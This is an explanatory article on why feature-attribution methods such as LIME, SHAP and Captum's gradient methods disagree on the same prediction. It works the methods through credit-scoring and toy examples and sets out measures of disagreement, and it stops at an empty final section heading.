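# Disagreement among feature-attribution methods such as LIME, SHAP and those in Captum, and why it matters for high-stakes decisions

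## What does a feature attribution say about a prediction?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past examples to turn inputs, called features, into an output, called a prediction. A credit model, for example, predicts an applicant's risk of default from features such as income and the number of late payments. For a model that analyzes scans, the features can be pixels. Developers, lenders and medical researchers compute attributions because many accurate models, including deep neural networks, are too complex for anyone to read directly. The best-known tools are LIME, SHAP and the software library Captum. Different methods, and different settings of one method, often give conflicting scores for the same prediction.

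A refused loan shows how such a conflict can arise. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a model on a large set of simulated credit records and refused the riskiest fifth of applicants. One refused applicant had an account 90 or more days past due and was using 53 percent of a revolving credit limit (cards and similar lines) of about $31,000. To explain the refusal, Sudjianto and Burakov compared this applicant separately with two groups of 50 people who had narrowly passed. The first group was chosen at random. The second contained those whom the model's decision trees most often sorted together with the applicant.

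| Part of the credit record | Against random narrow passes | Against similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Installment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in score | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The units are log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default, so a gap of 1.76 means the applicant's estimated odds of default are nearly six times those of the comparison group. In the first column, late payments are the main reason for the refusal, and revolving credit counts very slightly in the applicant's favor. In the second column, revolving credit is the main reason.

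The two columns use the same model, applicant and formula, and differ only in the comparison group. The random group used 53 percent of its credit limits on average, the same as the applicant, so revolving credit could explain little of the difference in score, but only about half of that group had any late payments. In the similar group, everyone had a late payment, but average use of credit was 27 percent. A reference input, or set of inputs, used for comparison in this way is called a baseline, and every number in the table is relative to one. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the shift was unusually large, but swapping the baseline changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the refused applicants in their simulation.

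Both columns are local explanations, meaning that they concern one prediction. A global explanation summarizes a model's behavior over many predictions. This difference is easy to miss in comparisons of methods. For example, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found on a credit-risk task that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top-ranked feature, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. Those rankings are global, so the two methods could disagree much more or much less about a particular borrower.

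Both columns are also post hoc explanations, computed after training without changing the model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish such explanations from interpretability, which they define as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model from its structure alone. A short scorecard is interpretable in this sense, but attaching an attribution to a complex model does not make the model interpretable.

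### What LIME, SHAP and Captum are

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving most weight to copies close to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, which is what "model-agnostic" means. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count toward the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can weigh that list against medical knowledge.

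SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases them on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's output over all orders in which the features can be added. The number of orders grows rapidly with the number of features, so SHAP methods approximate the value or exploit the model's structure. Kernel SHAP works with any model, Linear SHAP with linear models, and Deep SHAP with neural networks. The methods also differ in what they substitute for features not yet added, so a report that income has a SHAP value of 0.3 is incomplete unless it specifies both the method and the substitute.

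Captum is an open-source library of feature-attribution methods for PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. In *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) describe it as bringing together two broad kinds of method. Perturbation methods change or remove features and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* cover LIME, Kernel SHAP, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP, Shapley Value Sampling, Integrated Gradients and others, and its *API Reference* adds classes for attributing the output of language models.

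The claim "Captum disagrees with SHAP" can't be checked without knowing which Captum method was used. If it was Captum's version of Kernel SHAP, both computations estimate the same quantity, and a gap between them points to different settings, sampling noise or a bug. If it was Integrated Gradients, the gap may only reflect different definitions of importance.

Raw scores from different methods are hard to compare. LIME's scores are coefficients of a fitted linear model, while SHAP's are shares of a difference in output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work, and 24 said that the scores of different methods are not directly comparable. They compare the top features, their order and their signs instead.

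### Completeness and linearity

Each column of the table above adds up, apart from rounding, to the gap in score at the bottom. This property is completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline output. In symbols, if *f* is the model, *x* the input, *x′* the baseline and φ₁ to φ*d* the attributions of its *d* features,

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ*d* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*).

When the baseline is a set of inputs, the average output over the set replaces *f*(*x′*). Lundberg and Lee call a closely related condition local accuracy and show that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee it.

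Completeness requires only that the contributions add up to the gap. Late payments can contribute 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 because other parts of the record offset the excess. Two lists with different leading reasons can both meet this requirement. Sudjianto and Burakov say of their own figures that exact reconciliation shows an allocation accounts for a chosen contrast, but cannot show that the contrast was appropriate.

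An attribution method satisfies linearity if, in any model without interactions, it scores each feature as if that feature stood alone. In such a model, each feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Suppose a risk score is twice the number of late payments plus three times the number of recent credit applications. If an applicant has three late payments and the baseline is one, late payments should receive 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, regardless of the number of credit applications. The property also applies when features have curved effects, as long as those effects add together. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) uses "linearity" for a related rule, that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

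*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists Integrated Gradients and SHAP as both complete and linear. For SHAP, this applies to marginal SHAP, the version that fills in missing features independently of the known ones. Researchers do not agree that these properties define a correct explanation, though much of their appeal is that they sound like minimum standards for a sensible one. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness overly restrictive and keep only linearity in their framework.

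### What the model used, what would change its output, and what causes the outcome

A reader who sees "late payments, +1.87" may conclude that the model relied on late payments, that fewer late payments would have improved the score, or that late payments cause default. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Two versions of SHAP can give different answers even about which features a model used. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on US health-survey data to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features given the known ones, gave it credit because it is correlated with features that the model did use. Chen and colleagues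 describe the marginal version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data. Crediting an absent feature misrepresents the model's formula, but it can help someone check whether a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature that its developers excluded.

Completeness can make it harder to tell from an attribution whether changing a feature would change the output. Suppose a credit model has a single feature, the percentage *u* of a credit limit in use, and a risk score of ((*u* − 50)/10)². Because there is only one feature, any complete method must give it an attribution equal to the applicant's score minus the baseline's score.

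- An applicant at 80 percent, against a baseline of 20 percent, has a score of 9, and so does the baseline. The attribution is zero, yet cutting use to 70 percent would bring the score down to 4.
- An applicant at 30 percent, against a baseline of 50 percent, has a score of 4 against 0. The attribution is +4, yet *raising* use to 40 percent would lower the score to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for complete and linear methods, a zero attribution does not in general imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, and a positive one does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output. They cite a clinical-trial study in which researchers made the first of these inferences, reading Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

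In some settings, feature attributions do show which changes to the inputs would most change the prediction. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted odds of default far more than following the conditional one. However, the model was linear in its log odds, and in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the amount that resetting it removes. This no longer holds when a model has curved effects or interactions. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to the loan example for a different reason, that it detaches the model from the context in which people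 use it. The objection has some force, because a real borrower cannot reset a credit balance to the average without also changing the percentage of the credit limit in use.

Feature attributions also don't establish what causes an outcome in the world. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of model on the same ten variables to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from people who had not, using data from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank health study. The four models were about equally accurate. SHAP ranked body mass index last in two of them, seventh in another and third in the fourth. For one participant, LIME counted alcohol consumption as evidence for a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Alcohol's effect on that person's heart does not depend on which model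 a researcher trained, so these scores describe the models.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, use small artificial data sets to show how a feature's predictive importance can differ from its causal effect. A consequence of the outcome can be an excellent predictor and receive high SHAP importance, although changing it would not change the outcome. The reverse happens when one feature affects the outcome only through another. If job loss led to default only through missed payments, it would add little to the predictions of a model that already included missed payments. SHAP would then give job loss little weight, though preventing it would prevent defaults. Estimating causal effects from observed data requires assumptions about how the data arose, and Sarpong and Commey note that users of attribution methods rarely state these assumptions.

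An attribution can still help in a search for causes. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. When the fitted model was sparse, conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than marginal SHAP did, because it spread credit over correlated genes, including ones the model had dropped. That gives a laboratory a better shortlist of genes to test next, though it would still need the tests to establish the causes.

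### Who uses attributions

Developers mostly want to know what the model used so that they can find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, a problem the accuracy figure had concealed. The word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. Auditors ask a similar question when they look for discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses Shapley values in an "Equal Treatment Inspector" and tests it on four prediction tasks from US census data.

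Lenders use feature attributions to explain refusals to applicants. US law requires them to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) shows how to derive these from a model. One applicant in its example had a predicted default probability of 29.4 percent, above a cutoff of 25 percent. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for nearly 60 percent of the gap between this prediction and the reference applicant's, and the number of recent credit inquiries accounted for about 31 percent, so these two became the stated reasons. Applicants will probably read such a letter as advice, but it is poor advice because they can only lengthen a credit history by waiting.

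Bilodeau and colleagues point to medical applications in intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a clinician may consult an attribution to judge whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. For this use, the attribution must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. An unfaithful attribution could persuade a doctor to accept a diagnosis that the model based on irrelevant evidence, such as a mark on the scan.

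Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, who used attributions both to understand their models and to explain them to customers and managers. Of these, 22 said they almost always run more than one method on the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan for which bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. This data scientist would trust the prediction only if the first explanation was correct.

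## How do LIME, SHAP and the methods in Captum calculate importance?

An invented credit score with two features is small enough to work through by hand with every method. Let *a* be an applicant's income and *b* the applicant's repayment record, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b*² + 0.1*a*.

A higher score is better. The first term is an interaction, because a good repayment record raises the score only if the applicant also has an income. The second term adds a small bonus for income alone. The applicant has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which scores 1.1, and the baseline has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, which scores 0. The results below are exact apart from rounding, so sampling error cannot explain any difference between methods.

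Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME can all work by switching features on (the applicant's value) and off (the baseline value). Two features give four combinations:

| Income | Repayment record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1.1 |
| on | off | 0.1 |
| off | on | 0 |
| off | off | 0 |

Switching income on adds 1.1 to the score if the repayment record is on, but only 0.1 if it is off. Switching the repayment record on adds 1.0 if income is on and nothing if it is off. For this score, the three methods differ only in how much weight they give each of these effects.

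### Occlusion

Occlusion starts from the full input, removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls:

φ*ᵢ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *i* set to its baseline value).

Removing income lowers the score from 1.1 to 0, so occlusion attributes 1.1 to income. Removing the repayment record lowers it to 0.1, so repayment receives 1.0. The two attributions add up to 2.1, almost twice the applicant's score. Removing either feature also removes the interaction term, so occlusion counts that term twice.

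Occlusion comes from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered different parts of a photograph with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. They wanted to know whether the model was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. The method uses only the model's outputs and requires one query for the original input plus one for each feature or patch removed.

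### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

The toy score's features can be added in two orders, and a Shapley value averages over both:

- If income comes first, it adds 0.1, and the repayment record then adds 1.0.
- If the repayment record comes first, it adds 0, and income then adds 1.1.

Income's average is (0.1 + 1.1)/2 = 0.60 and repayment's is (1.0 + 0)/2 = 0.50. They add up to 1.1, as completeness requires.

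For a model with *M* features, many orders share the same step, so the usual formula sums over sets of features instead:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The value function *v* defines what the model outputs when only the features in *S* are treated as known. The toy calculation sets every unknown feature to its value in one baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley. Marginal and conditional SHAP use different value functions.

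Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values by proving that, once the rule for switching features off is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must account for the whole output, and features already missing must receive zero attribution. The third condition, called consistency, is that a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features.

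An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2*ᴹ* sets of features. That is four for the toy score, about a million for 20 features and more than a billion for 30. Kernel SHAP reduces the work by turning the problem into a regression:

1. Draw a selection of masks, each a list of which features are on and which are off.
2. Query the model on the input that corresponds to each mask.
3. Give each mask the weight π = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*) ], where *s* is the number of features switched on and C(*M*, *s*) is the number of masks of that size.
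4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The formula gives infinite weight to the masks with all features off and all features on. In practice, the software forces the linear model to match the real one exactly at these two points, which are the baseline and the input respectively. Of the other masks, those that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight. With ten features, a mask with one or nine features on has a weight of 0.1, while a mask with five on has a weight of about 0.0014.

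In the toy score, the two masks with one feature on have equal weights of ½, and the constraints require the two attributions to sum to 1.1. The regression therefore minimizes

½(0.1 − φ*ₐ*)² + ½(0 − φ*ᵦ*)², subject to φ*ₐ* + φ*ᵦ* = 1.1,

where φ*ₐ* and φ*ᵦ* are the attributions of income and repayment. Without the constraint, the best values would be 0.1 and 0, which fall short of 1.1 by 1.0. Equal weights split that shortfall evenly, giving 0.60 and 0.50 again. With all masks included, Kernel SHAP returns the exact Shapley values. With a sample of masks, it returns an estimate.

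### Tree SHAP

Many credit models are ensembles of decision trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduces an algorithm that computes exact SHAP values for these models without visiting every set of features. When a tree splits on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the input would take, but if the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way.

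Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average prediction is 20. Learning that a patient has a fever raises the expected prediction to 40, and then learning of the cough raises it to 80. In the opposite order, the cough adds 20 and the fever 40. Averaging the two orders gives each symptom 30. The earlier Saabas method used only the order of the splits in the tree. If the tree splits on fever first, the method gives fever 20 and cough 40, although the two symptoms play identical roles. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points between the average and the patient's prediction, the most popular answer was an equal split.

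Computing SHAP values directly takes time proportional to *TL*2*ᴹ*, where *T* is the number of trees, *L* is the largest number of leaves (end points) in any tree and *M* is the number of features. Tree SHAP takes time proportional to *TLD*², where *D* is the depth of the deepest tree. It is faster because it goes down each tree only once, tracking what proportion of the feature sets of each size would reach each leaf. For 100 features and trees ten levels deep, this reduces a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ to a factor of 100. Tree SHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model of that kind with 1,000 trees. However, it needs access to the splits of every tree and the number of training examples at each split.

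### LIME

LIME also fits a linear model to masks, and Lundberg and Lee designed Kernel SHAP as a version of it with different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues define a LIME explanation as the simple model *g* that minimizes

Σ π(*z*) · ( *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*) )² + Ω(*g*), with π(*z*) = exp( −*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ² ).

In this formula, *z′* is a mask, *z* is the altered input that it produces and *D*(*x*, *z*) is the distance between the altered input and the original. The width σ determines how fast the weight π falls with distance. The term Ω penalizes complexity, which in practice means that the user sets a maximum number of features. The algorithm runs as follows:

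1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make altered copies by keeping a random selection of the parts. LIME deletes the other words or turns the other patches grey.
3. Query the model on each copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Select the features to show and fit a linear model to them.

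For the toy score, suppose that removing a feature halves a copy's weight, which follows from the formula if the squared distance is the number of features removed and σ is about 1.2. The copy with both features on then has a weight of 1, each copy with one feature on has ½, and the empty copy has ¼. The regression can include all four copies, so LIME doesn't need a random sample here.

Under these weights, a comparison made with the other feature on counts twice as much as one made with it off. Income's coefficient is (2 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.1)/3 = 0.77, and repayment's is (2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0)/3 = 0.67. The whole fitted model is

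*g* = −0.44 + 0.77 (if income is on) + 0.67 (if repayment is on),

which gives the applicant 0.99 instead of the true 1.1, since LIME has no constraints like Kernel SHAP's.

The user chooses the width σ. As σ shrinks toward zero, LIME's result for the toy score approaches occlusion's 1.1 and 1.0. As σ grows, the weights of the four copies become nearly equal and the result approaches the Shapley values of 0.60 and 0.50. This agreement with Shapley values is specific to the two-feature case. With ten features and the halving rule, LIME's weight for a copy with nine features on is 256 times its weight for a copy with one on, whereas Kernel SHAP weights the two copies equally.

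LIME may query the model thousands of times to explain one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees. This took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from Inception, a large image classifier, took about ten minutes.

### The plain gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad

Gradient methods don't remove anything. The slopes of the toy score are

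∂*f*/∂*a* = *b*² + 0.1 = 1.1 and ∂*f*/∂*b* = 2*ab* = 2.0

at the applicant's values. Lowering income by 0.01 would lower the score by 0.011, and lowering the repayment record by the same amount would lower it by about 0.02. By this measure, repayment matters more.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the plain gradient to image classifiers. They reasoned that the pixels with the steepest slopes are the ones that need the least change to affect the class score most. Their maps show the absolute value of each pixel's slope, using the largest value across the three color channels for color images, so they don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The calculation takes a single backward pass, the procedure that also computes slopes during neural network training. It uses no baseline, and its scores don't have to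 add up to a set total.

Multiplying each slope by the feature's value turns a rate of change into an estimated contribution:

φ*ᵢ* = *xᵢ* · ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box* that this product is a straight-line estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The toy result is again 1.1 for income and 2.0 for repayment, because both of the applicant's values are 1. Occlusion measures the same changes directly. It also gives 1.1 for income, since the score is a straight line in income. The true fall for repayment is only 1.0, because the slope shrinks as *b* falls.

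Multiplication by the input can also hide important features. A feature with a value of zero always receives zero, so if a program encodes black as 0, a black ball on a white background can never appear in the explanation. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give this example in *SmoothGrad*, where they address a different weakness of gradients. The slopes of an image classifier can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so a map of the slopes at one exact image tends to look speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input *n* times and averages the slopes:

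φ*ᵢ* = (1/*n*) Σ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* at *x* + noise.

The noise has a mean of zero. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when its standard deviation was 10 to 20 percent of the input's range, and they saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. Captum calls the technique NoiseTunnel and can combine it with most of its other methods.

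For the toy score, SmoothGrad's average over many noisy copies can be calculated exactly. Income receives 1.1 + σ², which is 1.14 when σ = 0.2, and repayment stays at 2.0. SmoothGrad changes little here because the toy score is already smooth.

### Integrated Gradients

A slope at one point can be zero even for a feature that made all the difference. Suppose that a score rises with *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give the feature nothing, although raising *x* from 0 to 2 took the score from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their method averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*, then multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

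φ*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* at *x′* + *t*(*x* − *x′*) d*t*.

In the flat example, the average slope from 0 to 2 is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature's attribution is 1, the full change in the output.

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the toy score's two features are always equal, with *a* = *b* = *t*. The attributions are

- income: ∫₀¹ (*t*² + 0.1) d*t* = 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43
- repayment: ∫₀¹ 2*t*² d*t* = 2/3 = 0.67

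and they add up to 1.1.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5 percent of the true value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the difference in output, and to use more points if the totals don't match. With 20 points, their formula gives the toy score attributions of 0.46 and 0.72, which total 1.18 and are about 7 percent too high. With 300 points, it gives 0.435 and 0.670, which total 1.105.

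### Why the results differ on the same score

| Method | Income | Repayment | Sum | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.10 | 2.00 | 3.10 | Repayment |
| Gradient times input | 1.10 | 2.00 | 3.10 | Repayment |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 0.2) | 1.14 | 2.00 | 3.14 | Repayment |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.10 | Repayment |
| Shapley values, Kernel SHAP | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | Income |
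| Occlusion | 1.10 | 1.00 | 2.10 | Income |
| LIME (weight halved per removal) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1.43 | Income |

The gradient methods rank the repayment record first, and the others rank income first. Each method's calculation is correct, and all the methods that use a baseline use the same one. A lender that reported only the main reason for a score would name either the repayment record or income, depending on the method.

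The methods disagree because *b* is squared. Methods that switch features on and off evaluate the score only where *b* is 0 or 1, where *b*² equals *b*, so the square doesn't affect their results. These methods credit income and repayment equally for the interaction, and the bonus of 0.1 puts income ahead. Gradient methods use slopes at values between 0 and 1 or at the applicant's own values, where squaring *b* doubles the relative effect of a small change in it.

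The conflict between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values is the most instructive because both methods are complete and both divide exactly 1.1 between the features. They take different routes from baseline to applicant. Integrated Gradients raises income and repayment together along the diagonal, while the Shapley calculation raises one feature fully and then the other, and averages the results over both orders. Each method has a uniqueness proof. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single route, only Integrated Gradients always treats interchangeable features alike. This proof doesn't cover Shapley values, which average over several routes. Lundberg and Lee's proof for Shapley values covers only inputs that are either on or off.

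Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme case. The model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have been raised. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

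A method's name does not always indicate which group of methods its results will match. Captum's Gradient SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over a set of baselines. Given only the baseline (0, 0) and no added noise, it converges to 0.43 and 0.67 on the toy score, so it ranks repayment first despite having SHAP in its name. Similarly, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) discusses a variant of LIME called C-LIME, which adds small random amounts to each feature instead of switching features off. With enough samples, C-LIME gives the same result as SmoothGrad without calculating any slopes, which is 1.14 and 2.00 on the toy score.

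Han and colleagues show that eight methods, including all those in the table, amount to fitting a linear model to the original model. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion fit the original model's outputs on masked inputs, while the gradient methods fit its slopes at points near the input or along a line through it. The methods therefore differ in which altered inputs they use and what they match on those inputs. Han and colleagues also object that LIME's linear model takes on/off inputs even when the original model takes continuous ones, so it does not strictly approximate the same function.

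Captum also includes DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each unit in a neural network with its activity at the baseline and passes the differences back to the inputs. Deep SHAP builds on this method. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize DeepLIFT because two networks that always give the same output can receive different attributions. The toy score can illustrate this problem, using the multiplication rule that Shrikumar and colleagues give for an early version of DeepLIFT. If a programmer computes the first term as *a* × (*b* × *b*), income receives 0.60 and repayment 0.50. If it is written as (*a* × *b*) × *b*, income receives 0.35 and repayment 0.75. The two formulas are mathematically equal and both pairs of attributions add up to 1.1, but the leading feature changes. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs, so rewriting the formula does not affect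 them.

### Access and cost

An outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can use occlusion, Kernel SHAP or LIME. Gradient methods normally require access to the model itself, and the model's output must have usable slopes. A tree ensemble has none, because its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at each split. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore rule out Integrated Gradients for such models. A lender with a tree-based credit model will probably use Tree SHAP instead.

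| Method | What it needs | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | Slopes | One backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Slopes | One backward pass per noisy copy, often 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | Slopes and a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Occlusion | Outputs and a baseline | One query per feature, plus one |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs and a baseline | 2*ᴹ* queries for *M* features |
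| Kernel SHAP | Outputs and a baseline | One query per sampled mask |
| LIME | Outputs and a way to remove features | One query per altered copy, often thousands |
| Tree SHAP | The structure of the trees | One trip down each tree |

When the baseline is a set of inputs, the work for methods that compare against each member grows with the size of the set.

Running times depend heavily on settings. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) reports times for four of these methods on neural networks trained on artificial tables with 20 features, each with a test set of 1,000 records. Per table, Deep SHAP took about 33 seconds with 200 background records for comparison, and LIME took about 15 seconds with 1,000 altered copies per record. Integrated Gradients took 2 seconds with 50 points, and gradient times input took 0.01 seconds.

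Methods that remove features one at a time need many queries for images, because every pixel can be a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following even one Shapley order would take 10,000 queries. In a test by Kokhlikyan and colleagues on a single color photograph, Feature Ablation, Captum's general version of occlusion, took 140 seconds on one graphics processor. Integrated Gradients took 42 seconds, even with 2,990 points on the line. Using eight processors cut these times to 22 and 15 seconds.

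## How often do the methods disagree, and how is that measured?

An invented score can show that two correct calculations may rank features differently, but not how often this happens with models trained on real data. Krishna and colleagues made the first broad attempt to find out, in a study released in 2022 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Neely and colleagues had already used rank correlation to show that several methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues added a definition of disagreement that came from people who use the methods, and examined what those people do when explanations conflict.

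### What data scientists count as disagreement

Of the 25 data scientists in the interviews, 21 had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. All of them worked for technology or financial companies in the United States, and 16 had used explanation methods for more than two years. They described four kinds of conflict:

- The top features differ. Interviewees usually look at the top five to ten, and 21 called this set the most critical information in an explanation.
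- A top feature has opposite signs in the two explanations (19 people).
- The top features come in a different order (18 people).
- Two features of special interest swap places (16 people). One interviewee often checks whether salary matters more than credit score in loan approvals.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose that two methods explain the same loan decision and that each lists its top three features by absolute size, with the largest first:

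- Explanation A: income (+), debts (−), age (+)
- Explanation B: debts (−), income (−), tenure (+)

Tenure is how long the applicant has held the current job. Four of the measures use only these top-*k* lists, here with *k* = 3. The other two compare the order of a whole set of features, so suppose the model has only these four features, with tenure last in A and age last in B.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
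|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* that appears in both lists | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order | 4/6 |
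| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for the two full rankings | 0.60 |

Income and debts are in both lists, but only debts has the same sign in both, and neither feature has the same position. Of the six possible pairs, the explanations reverse two: income and debts, and age and tenure. Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of features and *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here every feature moves by one place, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 0.60.

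A researcher could therefore report either that A and B agree on two thirds of their features or that they have no rank agreement. The applicant could not learn from either figure that the two explanations give income opposite signs.

The scores also need to be compared with chance. Two random rankings put half of all pairs in the same order on average, so a pairwise rank agreement of 0.5 is no better than chance. For feature agreement, the chance level depends on how many features there are to choose from. If each list contains the top five of seven features, two lists must share at least three, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. Rank agreement for the same random lists averages only 0.14. Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of the other five measures is below 0.75. The 0.75 threshold is demanding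 for rank agreement but barely above chance for feature agreement with five of seven features.

Measures that use rank can also exaggerate small differences, because a tiny change in score can swap the ranks of two features with nearly equal scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which compares repeated SHAP explanations of the same cases, found rank disagreement even where the scores overall had changed little. It still recommends checking the top features, since they are usually all that people read.

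### Results for tables, text and images

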